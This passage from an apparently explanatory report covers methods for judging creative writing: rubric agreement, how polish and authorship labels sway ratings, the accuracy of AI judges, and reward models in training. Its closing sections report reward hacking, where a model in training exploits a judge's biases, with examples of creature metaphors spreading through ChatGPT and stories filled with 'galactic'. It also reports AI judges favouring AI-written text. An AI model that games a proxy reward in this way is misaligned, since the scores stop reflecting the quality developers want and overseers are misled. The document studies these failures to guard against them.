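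Of the 65 criteria that levelled off, 41 concern humour. Showing the second model 90 labeled texts instead of 30 did not help with the 65, and adding examples to the wording made little difference on average. All 65 also stayed below the ceiling with GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the original 14 models.

People often do better, though the researchers found published studies of human agreement for only 37 of the 65 criteria and none for the rest. People agreed moderately or well on 28 of those 37, which gives the paper's figure of 76%. Trained annotators reached a kappa of .72 on whom a dark-humour meme was mocking, but comedians rating the originality of jokes reached only .19. The highest figures come mostly from trained coders using a fixed set of written definitions. Written criteria can therefore work for some of these concepts when the people using them are trained and share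 enough background knowledge.

People often disagree about the criteria that transferred well between models, or might in future. Agreement was poor on 53% of the 679 such criteria for which the researchers found a study. Over a third of those poor results come from one source, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, and many of the studies measured something only loosely similar to the criterion. Still, two models can agree on what "good pacing" means when human readers do not, perhaps because the models share one narrow interpretation.

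Recovery can be high even when the first model has not understood the criterion. If it is meant to look for well-built plots but says yes to every long story, the second model can easily work out "long stories". Low recovery can also mislead. Given only a definition, one large model answered no to every text for 121 of the 449 criteria in a follow-up test, which left the second model nothing to work out. Still, where human labels existed, better recovery tended to go with more accurate labels, with correlations from .37 to .68. The sorting of individual criteria is also uncertain, since 163 of them had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same group again.

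A model may also apply a rubric inconsistently. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports only 40% consistency when an AI judge evaluated the same item three times.

A rubric can reasonably include features such as a joke's punchline. Criteria about a whole story need to be tested first, by having people who didn't help write the rubric apply it to stories that experts have already judged. For voice, parody or a community's in-jokes, it is safer to ask people who know that community to choose between works and explain their choice.

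## Controlling for surface polish and irrelevant cues

Features that have little to do with quality can sway any form of judgment. A judge may prefer a story because it is longer, reads smoothly or carries a famous name. General readers' slight preference for AI prose, for example, may come partly from how easily it reads. Adding judges does not cancel a bias they share, so the experimenter has to remove these influences or measure them.

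### How polish raises a rating

Part of the explanation is fluency, the ease with which people take something in. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarises research showing that people experience this ease as liking and also take it as a sign that something is true or familiar. A reader who enjoys a paragraph because its sentences are short and its phrases familiar may credit the writer with insight. The halo effect adds to this, because one good feature improves people's judgment of the rest. People tend to think well of an attractive stranger's character, and a reader who admires a story's first sentence may rate its plot generously.

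Polish can matter even in plain writing. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compared ratings of ten pairs of texts, each with one human text and one AI text. Raters saw no difference in quality in six pairs and preferred the AI text in three. In those three, the human text was informal, with obvious typos and unfinished sentences.

In a classic design experiment, Kurosu and Kashimura (1995) showed people different layouts of a cash machine's screen and asked how beautiful each one was and how easy it looked to use. The two ratings were strongly correlated. People had only looked at the layouts, so Tractinsky and colleagues (2000) had participants operate a simulated machine, and separately varied how attractive it was and how well it worked. After using it, participants still rated the attractive versions as easier to use, but how well the machine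 worked had no such effect on their ratings. Ratings of ease of use are therefore a poor substitute for watching people use an interface.

Irrelevant cues can also sway experts. Tsay (2013) played people short clips of the three finalists in classical music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Both novices and professional musicians did clearly better than chance with silent video, but not with sound alone or with sound and video together. The correct answer was the original jury's decision, so the juries may also have responded to what they saw. The clips were only seconds long and the finalists were all excellent, which made them hard to tell apart by sound and may have exaggerated the effect. Still, a reference standard can contain the same bias that an experimenter is trying to detect in weaker judges, so expert panels need the same controls as other judges.

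### AI poems that are easy to read

The best-known case in writing is Porter and Machery (2024), *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. The researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten famous poets and used the first five it wrote for each. In one experiment, described in Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations. They correctly identified whether a person or AI wrote each poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

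In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. The 230 who were told nothing about the authors gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for overall quality and the human poems 4.18. Porter and Machery suggested that readers preferred the AI poems partly because these were more straightforward. In the first experiment, people had complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense.

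Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts that explanation but rejects the original paper's title. Davis found almost no original thoughts, metaphors or phrases in the 50 AI poems, and almost all of them used the same few forms. A simple rule based on stanza and rhyme scheme correctly classifies about 88% of both the AI poems and the human ones. The poems were easy to tell apart, but readers didn't know what to look for. Davis expects that five examples of each kind would have taught them.

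Davis also notes that the chosen poets are difficult and that readers might have preferred Longfellow or Robert Frost. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the collection were in Middle English. In the rating experiment, the human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, while the AI poems imitated five other poets. The 1.12-point gap therefore partly reflects which poets the researchers compared.

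Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in Czech in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*. They cut published poems at a natural break, had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza, and compared it with the poet's own. None of the 126 readers saw both versions. On a five-point scale starting at 0, readers rated how much they liked the stanzas, giving the AI ones an average of 2.0 and the human ones 1.4. For modern poems, they also thought the AI stanzas made more sense (2.49 against 1.61). GPT-4.5 often added rhymes to poems that had none. One unrhymed poem about jellyfish may allude to a war memorial, and GPT-4.5 continued it with rhymes that the researchers compare to clichéd love poetry. A reader who sees only that stanza may enjoy the rhyme without knowing that it breaks the poem's form, so judges need to see enough of a work to tell whether a pleasing feature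 belongs there.

Literary training may not help people recognise newer AI verse. *Creating a digital poet (2026)* tested 50 humanities students and graduates on poems by established poets and by a model that had been through a poetry workshop. The participants attributed 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems to a human. With only 150 judgments of each kind of poem, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

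### Telling polish from merit

A feature such as clarity can be part of a work's merit in one experiment and surface polish in another. A verse on a greeting card should be clear at once, whereas Porter and Machery argue that the difficulty of the human poems is part of their appeal because the poems reward study.

Correlations between ratings can't settle whether clarity contributes to a poem's creativity or is an irrelevant cue. *Evaluation of Poetic Creativity* (Chaudhuri, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 96 readers' ratings of 36 poems, each shown for 30 seconds. Clarity correlated with creativity at .42, but it did not improve predictions of creativity once the analysis accounted for the poem's appeal, how surprising it was and how pleasant it made readers feel. This doesn't prove that clarity is irrelevant, since accounting for appeal would hide clarity's contribution if readers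 found a poem appealing because they understood it. Each reader also gave all the ratings for a poem in quick succession, so their overall impression of the poem could have influenced every rating (a halo effect).

A better method is to change only one feature. An editor could, for instance, make a story's sentences clearer without changing its events or images. The added clarity counts as merit for that task if experts who read both versions closely prefer the new one, and as polish by the experts' standard if only general readers prefer it.

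Ornament needs the same scrutiny, because unusual wording is easily mistaken for creativity. One automatic measure scores how rare a sequence of words is in a collection of trillions of words. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the judgments of 26 professional writers. The writers read passages of about 400 words, half from *The New Yorker* and half by AI models, and gave 8,618 ratings of individual expressions. They judged whether each expression made sense by itself, made sense in the passage, and was novel. The researchers counted an expression as creative only if it met all three criteria.

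Rarer word sequences were more likely to be creative, and an increase of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds. But rarity cannot substitute for judgment. About 91% of the ratings in the rarest quarter did not count the expression as creative, though this share is high partly because the writers called an expression novel in only 7% of their ratings. About a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of ordinary words but foreshadows what comes later.

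In passages by the two open-source models in the main study, rarer expressions were less likely to fit their context, a pattern absent from the human passages. A smaller follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. GPT-5 wrote of someone saying blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that one writer judged out of place. A phrase like that might impress a hurried reader, so experimenters testing whether judges can look past ornate wording should ask them what the phrase contributes to the passage.

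### Labels and guesses about the author

Readers' ratings of a text can depend on who they think wrote it. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people, Raj, Berg and Seamans had participants read the same writing with different information about its author. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers learned that AI was involved. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the researchers tried to remove the effect by varying the genre and characters, giving the AI a name and gender, describing the work as a collaboration with a person, and asking some readers to judge only qualities such as coherence and logic. None of this reliably helped, so an experimenter can't rely on telling judges to ignore an AI label.

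*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label when 254 people each read one of two 200-word stories. Average ratings were 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. The drop from 4.72 to 4.52 is about 4%, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size, so it does not rule out a penalty that small. The low ratings without a label are harder to explain. The label did strongly affect how much work people thought had gone into the story, with a typical estimate of 148 minutes for a human author and six minutes for an AI.

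The penalty also varies between people. PsyPost (2023) describes an experiment with two AI-made paintings, one of them labeled as AI-made. Only people who saw creativity as uniquely human felt less awe at that one. Ratings may also exaggerate the penalty's practical consequences. In a study of over 650 people, described by its researchers in Stuff (2025), most spent as much time and money on a story labeled as AI-generated as on one labeled as human-written.

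*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tests how far labels can move a choice. It uses Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin paired 30 of the exercises with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles and asked 556 people which version matched the style better.

| What readers saw | Chose the AI version |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
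| True labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

The texts were the same throughout, so the labels alone account for the 13.7-point difference between the last two rows. They turned a small majority for the AI version into a small majority against it.

Even without labels, judges may guess whether a human or an AI made a work. Chen and colleagues reanalysed Porter and Machery's data and found that readers who weren't told who wrote the poems rated those they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than those they attributed to AI. Telling other readers that a named poet rather than an AI had written the poems raised ratings by a similar amount (0.81 points). The guesses may have affected the ratings, but liking a poem may also have led people to assume that a human wrote it. In an online test of 50 pictures, Chen and colleagues found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to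 call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, whether or not a human had made it.

An experimenter who asks judges afterwards which works they think AI wrote should interpret the answers cautiously. Judges may have rejected a story because they suspected AI wrote it, or they may have suspected AI because they disliked the story. To test whether suspicion affects verdicts, the experimenter can show an authorship label to a random subset of judges and compare their verdicts with those of judges who saw no label.

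### A procedure for running the comparison

An experimenter comparing stories by two writers or models could take these steps:

1. **Blind the judges.** Remove names, dates and anything else that identifies the source. Haverals and Martin kept all mention of AI out of the instructions for their blind group. Porter and Machery's consent page, by contrast, told everyone that the study was about authorship.
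2. **Randomise the order.** Show each story first in about half its comparisons, and give each judge the pairs in a different order. Leave questions about authorship until the end, so that they do not make judges suspicious of the next story.
3. **Match what does not matter.** Use the same font and layout, correct spelling unless spelling is part of the task, and ask both writers for the same number of words. Set a limit in advance, such as a 10% difference in length, and replace pairs that exceed it. Cutting a finished story to fit could remove its ending.
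4. **Measure what could not be matched.** Before looking at the verdicts, decide which remaining features count as style and record them for every story.
5. **Correct for those features,** and report the result both with and without the correction.
6. **Test the judges directly** on stories in which polish and merit point in opposite directions.

### Correcting for length and style

For the fifth step, the experimenter can add a style term to the Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices into estimates of quality:

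logit P(A beats B) = qA − qB + β(zA − zB)

P is the probability that a judge prefers A's story. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 when the two stories are equally likely to win. The q terms are the quality of the two writers or models, z is a feature of their stories such as length, and β is how much one more unit of that feature adds to the logit. The model can include several features, each with its own β and z.

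Suppose that model A's stories beat model B's 70% of the time, but are 200 words longer, and that each extra 100 words adds .25 to the logit. These figures are invented, and the calculation is:

- A's observed advantage: ln(.70 / .30) = .85
- The part due to length: 2 × .25 = .50
- What remains: .85 − .50 = .35
- The corresponding win rate: 1 / (1 + e^−.35), or about 59%

A would still be expected to win about 59% of comparisons between stories of equal length. This figure depends on β, which is an estimate. If the data are compatible with β values from .15 to .35, the corrected win rate could be anywhere from about 63% down to 54%, and the experimenter should report that range.

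Swapping the labels in Haverals and Martin's study changed the logit by about 0.56, slightly more than the 200 extra words did in this example.

The model can separate length from quality only if length varies within each writer's work. If every story has its own quality term q, or if writer A's stories are always exactly 200 words longer than writer B's, any value of the length coefficient β will fit the verdicts equally well, because the q terms can adjust to compensate. The experimenter therefore needs many stories of different lengths from each writer.

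Even then, the correction can remove real merit. Longer stories may win because the writers used the extra words to develop a character or prepare for an ending. In that case β includes the value of the character and the ending, and subtracting it penalises better writing. The risk is greatest when good work needs the feature being corrected for, as a story about a long marriage might need more scenes than a joke does.

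To measure the effect of padding alone, the experimenter can take some stories, add 100 words that experts agree contribute nothing, and have judges compare the two versions. If the padded version wins 53% of the time, padding adds only about .12 to the log-odds of winning per 100 words. Correcting for length with that figure gives A a win rate of about 65% in the example, instead of 59%. The difference between the two corrected win rates suggests how much of the apparent length effect came from the content of the extra words.

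Some features should not be corrected for as style. Correcting for clichés, for example, would remove the penalty for using them. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count the novel expressions per word in pairs of passages, and experts tended to prefer the passage that had them at a higher rate. Correcting for novelty would therefore remove credit for something the experts apparently valued.

### Testing judges with hollow and rough stories

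The literary critic I. A. Richards tried an early version of the sixth step in the 1920s, giving students 13 poems without the authors' names. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which many of the students praised a piece of bombast by Alfred Noyes and gave a sonnet by John Donne a chilly reception. But the poems differed in every respect, so the experiment could not show what had misled them. An experimenter can learn more by writing the versions for the purpose. Here is a polished but hollow story:

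> Every Sunday, golden light spills across the table where Marta lays two places, one for herself and one for memory. Her son arrives, and together they sit in a silence woven from everything they have lost.

And here is a rough but strong one:

> Every Sunday Marta lays two places and cuts her husbands meat small as she did in his last year. This Sunday her son come to dinner and sits down infront of it. He eats all of it piece by small piece.

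The second story has several mistakes, but the son's action shows his grief and his kindness to his mother without naming either, while nothing happens in the first story, which has no mistakes. If experts have already agreed that the second story is stronger when both are equally polished, a judge who prefers the first has made an error. The experts should also check that the mistakes do not look like a deliberate narrative voice.

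The experimenter then makes a polished and a rough version of each story and counts errors in three kinds of pair. Invented results might look like this:

| Pair | Judges who choose the hollow story |
|---|---|
| Both stories polished | 20% |
| Strong story rough, hollow story polished | 45% |
| Strong story polished, hollow story rough | 7% |

The first row shows how often judges miss the difference when polish gives them no clue. In the second row, polish more than doubles the errors. The third row is meant to identify judges who have simply learned to distrust polish, since they would do well on the second kind of pair but choose the hollow story in the third.

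On the logit scale, the strong story's advantage falls from 1.39 in the first row to 0.20 in the second, so polish adds about 1.19. If polish has the same effect on every story, a polished version should beat a rough version of the same story about 77% of the time. The experimenter can check this with a few extra pairs. A very different result would mean that the effect of polish depends on the story, and that a single β cannot correct for it.

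A hundred independent judgments of each kind would be enough to detect a rise in errors from 20% to 45%. They should cover at least 20 stories, because a hundred verdicts on Marta's dinner would mostly show how people respond to that story. No judge should see two versions of the same story except in the extra pairs, which need separate judges. Since experts can be swayed too, a second group of experts should also take the test. If they make nearly as many errors as the general readers in the second row, the experimenter should correct the experts' verdicts for polish before using them as the reference standard.

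## Using AI models as judges of creative work

Paying several experts to read each story is too expensive in an experiment with thousands of stories, so many experimenters use an AI judge, a language or image model that scores or compares works. An AI judge costs far less than a panel of experts, but the experimenter has to find out whether its verdicts match anyone's and, if so, whose.

### Prompted judges and trained judges

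The simplest AI judge is a general-purpose model given instructions. The experimenter shows it two stories, asks it to compare them on qualities such as imagery, tension and insight, and has it finish by picking "A" or "B". This needs no training data, but the experimenter has little control over what the model treats as good writing.

The alternative is to train a reward model on pairs of works between which people have already chosen. It usually gives each work a score, s, and training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, which comes from the Bradley–Terry formula:

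loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(s_preferred − s_rejected)))

If the model scores the preferred story 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred story 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections. A generative reward model instead reads both stories together and learns to write "A" or "B", sometimes after a passage of reasoning.

Researchers test both kinds of judge on pairs of works that the judge has not seen. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the work that people preferred, and guessing gives 50%. If the judge gives scores instead of choices, researchers usually correlate the scores with human ratings.

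### Learning from Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of judge on stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts and vote on one another's work. Its training set has 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023, and its test set has 2,480 later pairs. Every story had at least 10 votes, and the vote counts in each pair differed by at least 25%.

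Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the team kept only pairs in which the newer story had more votes. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by always choosing the longer one. To prevent this, the team sorted the pairs into 100 bands by difference in length, then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

These corrections mattered more than the amount of data. When the team trained small reward models on much larger sets without the timing correction, accuracy on the corrected test levelled off at 65%. Without the length correction, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

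The ten prompted judges scored between 58% and 73%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest. The best trained judges reached 78%, although they were far smaller than the leading prompted models. Training a generative reward model to write out its reasoning before judging lowered its accuracy to 72%.

The 78% measures how well a judge predicts votes on one forum. In the 50 pairs that Fein and colleagues read, the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. Their best judge did much worse on five sets of writing preferences from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which mostly concern edited AI text. It scored 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four.

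The team also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, in batches of 64, and used the trained judge to pick the best and worst of each batch. Crowd workers who compared the two chose the story it had ranked best 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues count this as support for the judge, but the margin is small for stories from opposite ends of its ranking. This may be partly because general readers agree so little with one another that no judge could have predicted their individual choices well.

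### The same judges on another test

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. The researchers had 20 AI models write texts in English and Chinese, then removed about 15% for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and publishable), with three annotators for each text. The researchers kept a pair of texts if at least two of the three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. That left 1,800 pairs.

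Four reward models that only give each text a score averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%. Reward models reach 95% on an older benchmark of safety, facts and following instructions, so Ying and colleagues conclude that such judges have mainly learned to detect objective errors. But the older benchmark has different tasks as well as more errors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing errors. Errors also probably don't explain the higher scores on LitBench, where the losing stories were not generally ungrammatical or incoherent.

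The headline figures, 78% and 52.7%, exaggerate the difference between the two tests. The 78% comes from judges trained on votes from the same forum as the test. None of the four models behind the 52.7% had trained on the new annotators' preferences, and one was built to judge mathematics. Two prompted models took both tests and allow a closer comparison:

| | LitBench | Writing preference benchmark |
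|---|---|---|
| Works | Stories by Reddit users | AI texts, from poems to product manuals |
| Preferred work | The one with more votes | The one trained annotators scored higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 49.3% English, 52.0% Chinese |
| o4-mini | 70.0% | 56.6% English, 43.5% Chinese |

Even with the same models, accuracy in English fell by 13 to 22 percentage points. The tests used different texts, different people's preferences and different instructions to the judge, so the drop could come from any of these, and neither score measures a general ability to recognise good writing. A model may be able to predict what Reddit users enjoy but not what trained annotators consider creative. AI texts may also be harder to tell apart than stories by thousands of different people.

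Some judges did well on the harder test. One generative reward model that reasons before giving its verdict scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues attribute its accuracy to the reasoning, but two other models of the same type scored only 50% to 63%, and reasoning had lowered accuracy on LitBench. The higher-scoring model's training data or the base model it was built on might equally explain its scores.

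Some of the benchmark's results may be unreliable. Two of the four reward models behind the 52.7% average, one of them the mathematics model, have identical English scores in seven of eight genres. This may be a copying error, which would affect the average. The paper also highlights large swings between genres, such as a model that scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on role-playing. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so they probably rest on comparisons for only 11 poems. With so few, a model that guessed would often score far from 50%.

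### When the judge prefers AI writing

A judge can also favour one kind of author. In August 2026, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 stories by Reddit users with 100 by five recent AI models. They had 115 people, and the language model Llama 3.3, rate the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 scales without knowing who wrote them. The average scores on four of the scales were:

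| Scale | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People scored the AI stories slightly higher than the human stories on ten of the 11 scales, but the difference was statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11, and on nine of them it put a wider gap between AI and human stories than people did. Creativity was one of the two exceptions, probably because the judge gave human stories 4.90 and so had almost no room to score the AI stories higher.

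The AI judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six scales, including originality and creativity, so those scores could not be used to choose between AI stories.

It also did poorly at ranking the human stories. The rank correlation between its scores and people's was .23 for creativity and .01 for surprise. These figures are hard to interpret because each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. If a single rater's reliability was about .10, as it was for students in the earlier study of ten-minute stories, even a perfect measure of the raters' shared taste would correlate with their ratings at only about .3. On that assumption, .23 for creativity would be respectable, but .01 for surprise would still be poor.

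The judge's scores showed a wider gap between human and AI stories than people's ratings did. Noise in individual ratings can't easily explain this, because the gap is between averages over 100 stories of each kind. Translation might explain some of it. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian, and Gemini had translated the human stories. If the translation smoothed the human prose, it would have made the human and AI stories look more alike to people. Tutone and colleagues also tested only one judge, which was not among the strongest available.

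Two months later, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in stronger models in *Aligning Autoresearch*, which tested academic prose rather than fiction. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from well-written computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of about the same length. Both models were then shown the replacement and the original in both orders and simply asked which was better. They preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and which judged.

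Giving the judge a rubric strengthened its preference for the AI version. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric for each paper, and the AI version scored higher every time under those rubrics. The rubrics were mostly long lists of claims and results that a section ought to contain. A model could satisfy them by summarizing the whole paper in its introduction, while the human author lost points for details left out on purpose. A story rubric that rewards explaining every character's motives would similarly penalize a writer who deliberately left some unexplained.

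Li and colleagues then had another model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for generating rubrics so that the human sections would score higher. On five papers held back from this process, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind to 2.76 ahead. The new rubrics rewarded economy and careful selection, which seems like an improvement, but the procedure assumes that the human version is better, so it could also reward any habit that distinguishes people from machines. The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was largest for well-written papers (1.39 points) and smallest for poorly written ones (0.37). This suggests that the rubrics measure quality to some extent, but a bias towards human habits could explain why even the poorly written papers came out ahead.

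Judging creative work well takes a capable model as well as a good rubric. When Li and colleagues had several models judge continuations of published stories, most of the models scored the original author above the AI writer. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the AI writer higher using the same rubrics.

In the imitation study, general readers tended to prefer the AI excerpts, while writers with graduate training strongly preferred the human ones. An AI judge that prefers AI prose might therefore be an adequate substitute for general readers but a very poor one for experts.

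More elaborate prompting does not reliably bring a model's ratings closer to people's. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, asked seven models to rate 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence, and compared the scores with the average ratings of five people. For human-written texts, the models' average correlation with people was .40 for originality, .34 for creativity and .07 for attractiveness. For AI-written texts, the correlation for creativity was .20. Giving the models examples with scores, combining the votes of several models and having models debate brought no consistent improvement.

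### Images and the human ceiling

Developers of image generators use preference models in much the same way. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained one current example, HPSv3, on 1.17 million comparisons between images made from the same prompt. When Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, it matched the human choice in 66.8% of pairs from an older dataset, ImageRewardDB.

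An AI judge's accuracy at predicting which of two images people prefer means little unless we know how much people disagree. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the same image in every pair. Two people chosen at random will then agree 68% of the time (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2). A judge that always picks the more popular image will match a random person 80% of the time and a large panel's majority 100% of the time. An accuracy of 75% is therefore close to the maximum if each label is one person's choice, but if the labels are majority verdicts, it is below the 80% that a random person would score.

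Agreement between two people is thus not the ceiling, though researchers sometimes use it as one. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and five people did a simpler task, judging whether images met stated requirements. For requirements about text in the image, people agreed with one another 88% of the time, and Gemini matched their majority 84% of the time. If all the images were equally hard, one person would match the majority about 94% of the time, so Gemini was further behind people than the gap between 88% and 84% suggests.

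For HPSv3, there are measures of human agreement on other images:

- Ma and colleagues report 80% agreement among 20 professional artists on 600 pairs, and an average of 76.5% for the annotators of their main dataset.
- In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs and agreed 83.8% of the time when both made a choice. Counting ties as a third answer, their kappa was only .49.

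None of these figures shows how far HPSv3's 66.8% is from the best possible accuracy, because how often people agree depends on how different the images are. If two people would agree on 65% of the ImageRewardDB pairs, the best possible accuracy against one person's choices is at most about 77%. If they would agree on 84%, it could be as high as 91%. HPSv3 may therefore be fairly close to the limit or far below it, and finding out would require human judgments of the same pairs.

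Filtering the test data also changes the maximum accuracy a model can reach. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 mostly on image pairs where confidence in the annotators' verdict exceeded 95%. This gives the model clean examples to learn from, but a test filtered the same way would leave out the images people disagree about and so overstate the model's accuracy in use.

Accuracy also doesn't show what a judge's choices depend on. Su and colleagues gave HPSv3 two descriptions of the same image, only one of them correct, so the image's beauty could not help it choose. It chose the correct description 76.5% of the time on average, and 62.7% in one test of counting. A general vision model without preference training averaged 89.4%. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was built from this model, but Ma and colleagues name an earlier version, so it is uncertain how much accuracy was lost in preference training.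 But when Su and colleagues trained a smaller model on preferences, it also became worse at understanding images. They largely prevented this by adding pairs of descriptions of the same image to the training data. The resulting judge matched human preferences 66.3% of the time, about as often as HPSv3, but was much better at recognising what a picture contained.

### Ranking models and judging single works

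Developers often use AI judges to rank models, and a judge can do this well while being nearly useless for evaluating single works. Suppose models A and B each write a story for each of 500 prompts. People prefer A's story for 300 of the prompts, and so does the AI judge, but which 300 it picks is unrelated to which 300 they pick. Both put A clearly ahead, yet the judge agrees with people on only 52% of the pairs (.6 × .6 + .4 × .4), the rate expected by chance when each chooses A 60% of the time.

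The judge in this example could be favoring model A just because it uses more adjectives. Averaging over 500 stories turns a slight preference into a consistent ranking, whether or not the preference has anything to do with quality. If someone then added a good model with a plain style, the judge could rank it too low. A correlation between rankings of a dozen models is therefore weak evidence for using the judge to choose the best of ten stories, or to reward individual stories in training, where a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

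### Checks before trusting an AI judge

An experimenter can test a judge on about 300 new pairs like those it will compare. This would measure an accuracy of 75% to within about 5 percentage points.

1. **Choose whose verdict it should match.** Have at least five people from that group judge every pair.
2. **Compare it with a person.** Take one expert out of the panel at a time and calculate how often that expert matches the majority of the others. Then calculate how often the AI judge matches the same majorities. Set aside tied pairs for both.
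3. **Compare it with a crude rule.** If choosing the longer story does as well, the judge adds nothing.
4. **Look for perfect scores and ties.** If most works get the same score, ask for choices instead, then test those choices separately.
5. **Change what should not matter.** Reverse the order of each pair, reword the instructions and repeat some judgments. Report how many verdicts change.
6. **Separate the pairs by author.** Measure accuracy on two human works, two AI works and one of each. In the mixed pairs, compare how often the judge and the experts choose the AI work. Include a judge from a different developer than the writing model.
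7. **Give it the hollow and rough stories.** The judge should take the same test of polish as the human raters, along with some pairs containing planted flaws.
8. **Report each genre with its number of pairs.** A high average can hide failure on poetry, and a dramatic failure on 11 poems may be chance.

If the judge does about as well as a left-out expert on single works, and its errors do not favour one kind of author, it can take over most of the comparisons. Experts should still judge a random sample, and the experimenter should repeat the checks whenever the writing model changes, because the judge may not have seen work like the new model's.

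## Training a model on creative judgments

An AI judge that slightly overrates ornate prose does limited harm if an experimenter uses it once to rank a finished set of stories, because only a few stories will rank higher than they should. In training, however, the judge's scores determine which kinds of story the model writes more often. The judge then scores those stories, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times. The score becomes a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality the developers want. Over-optimization is training past the point where increases in the proxy reward reflect increases in quality.

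### How a small bias grows

At each step, the model writes several stories for one prompt, and training favours the kinds that scored above the group's average over those that scored below it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use an idealised formula for this adjustment:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the size of the step. Suppose that 2% of a model's stories feature a lighthouse keeper, and that the judge gives those stories a small undeserved bonus that multiplies their odds by 1.05 at each step. The judge's bias stays constant, but its effect compounds, so the stories' share rises to 2.1% after one step, 19% after 50, 73% after 100, and 99.7% after 200.

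These figures are invented, and they assume that lighthouse stories are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. They show why a judge can pass a test and still fail in training. A test on 300 pairs of stories would include only about a dozen stories about lighthouse keepers, too few for the bias to noticeably affect the judge's accuracy.

OpenAI accidentally rewarded ChatGPT for using metaphors about creatures, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The reward was meant to identify good answers in the "Nerdy" personality. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company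 removed the reward and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins immediately.

### What the damage looks like

The proxy reward cannot reveal over-optimization, because it keeps rising even as the writing gets worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model for 200 steps, using a reward model that predicts the Reddit votes in LitBench. The reward climbed steadily, but the model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark, graded by another AI model, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

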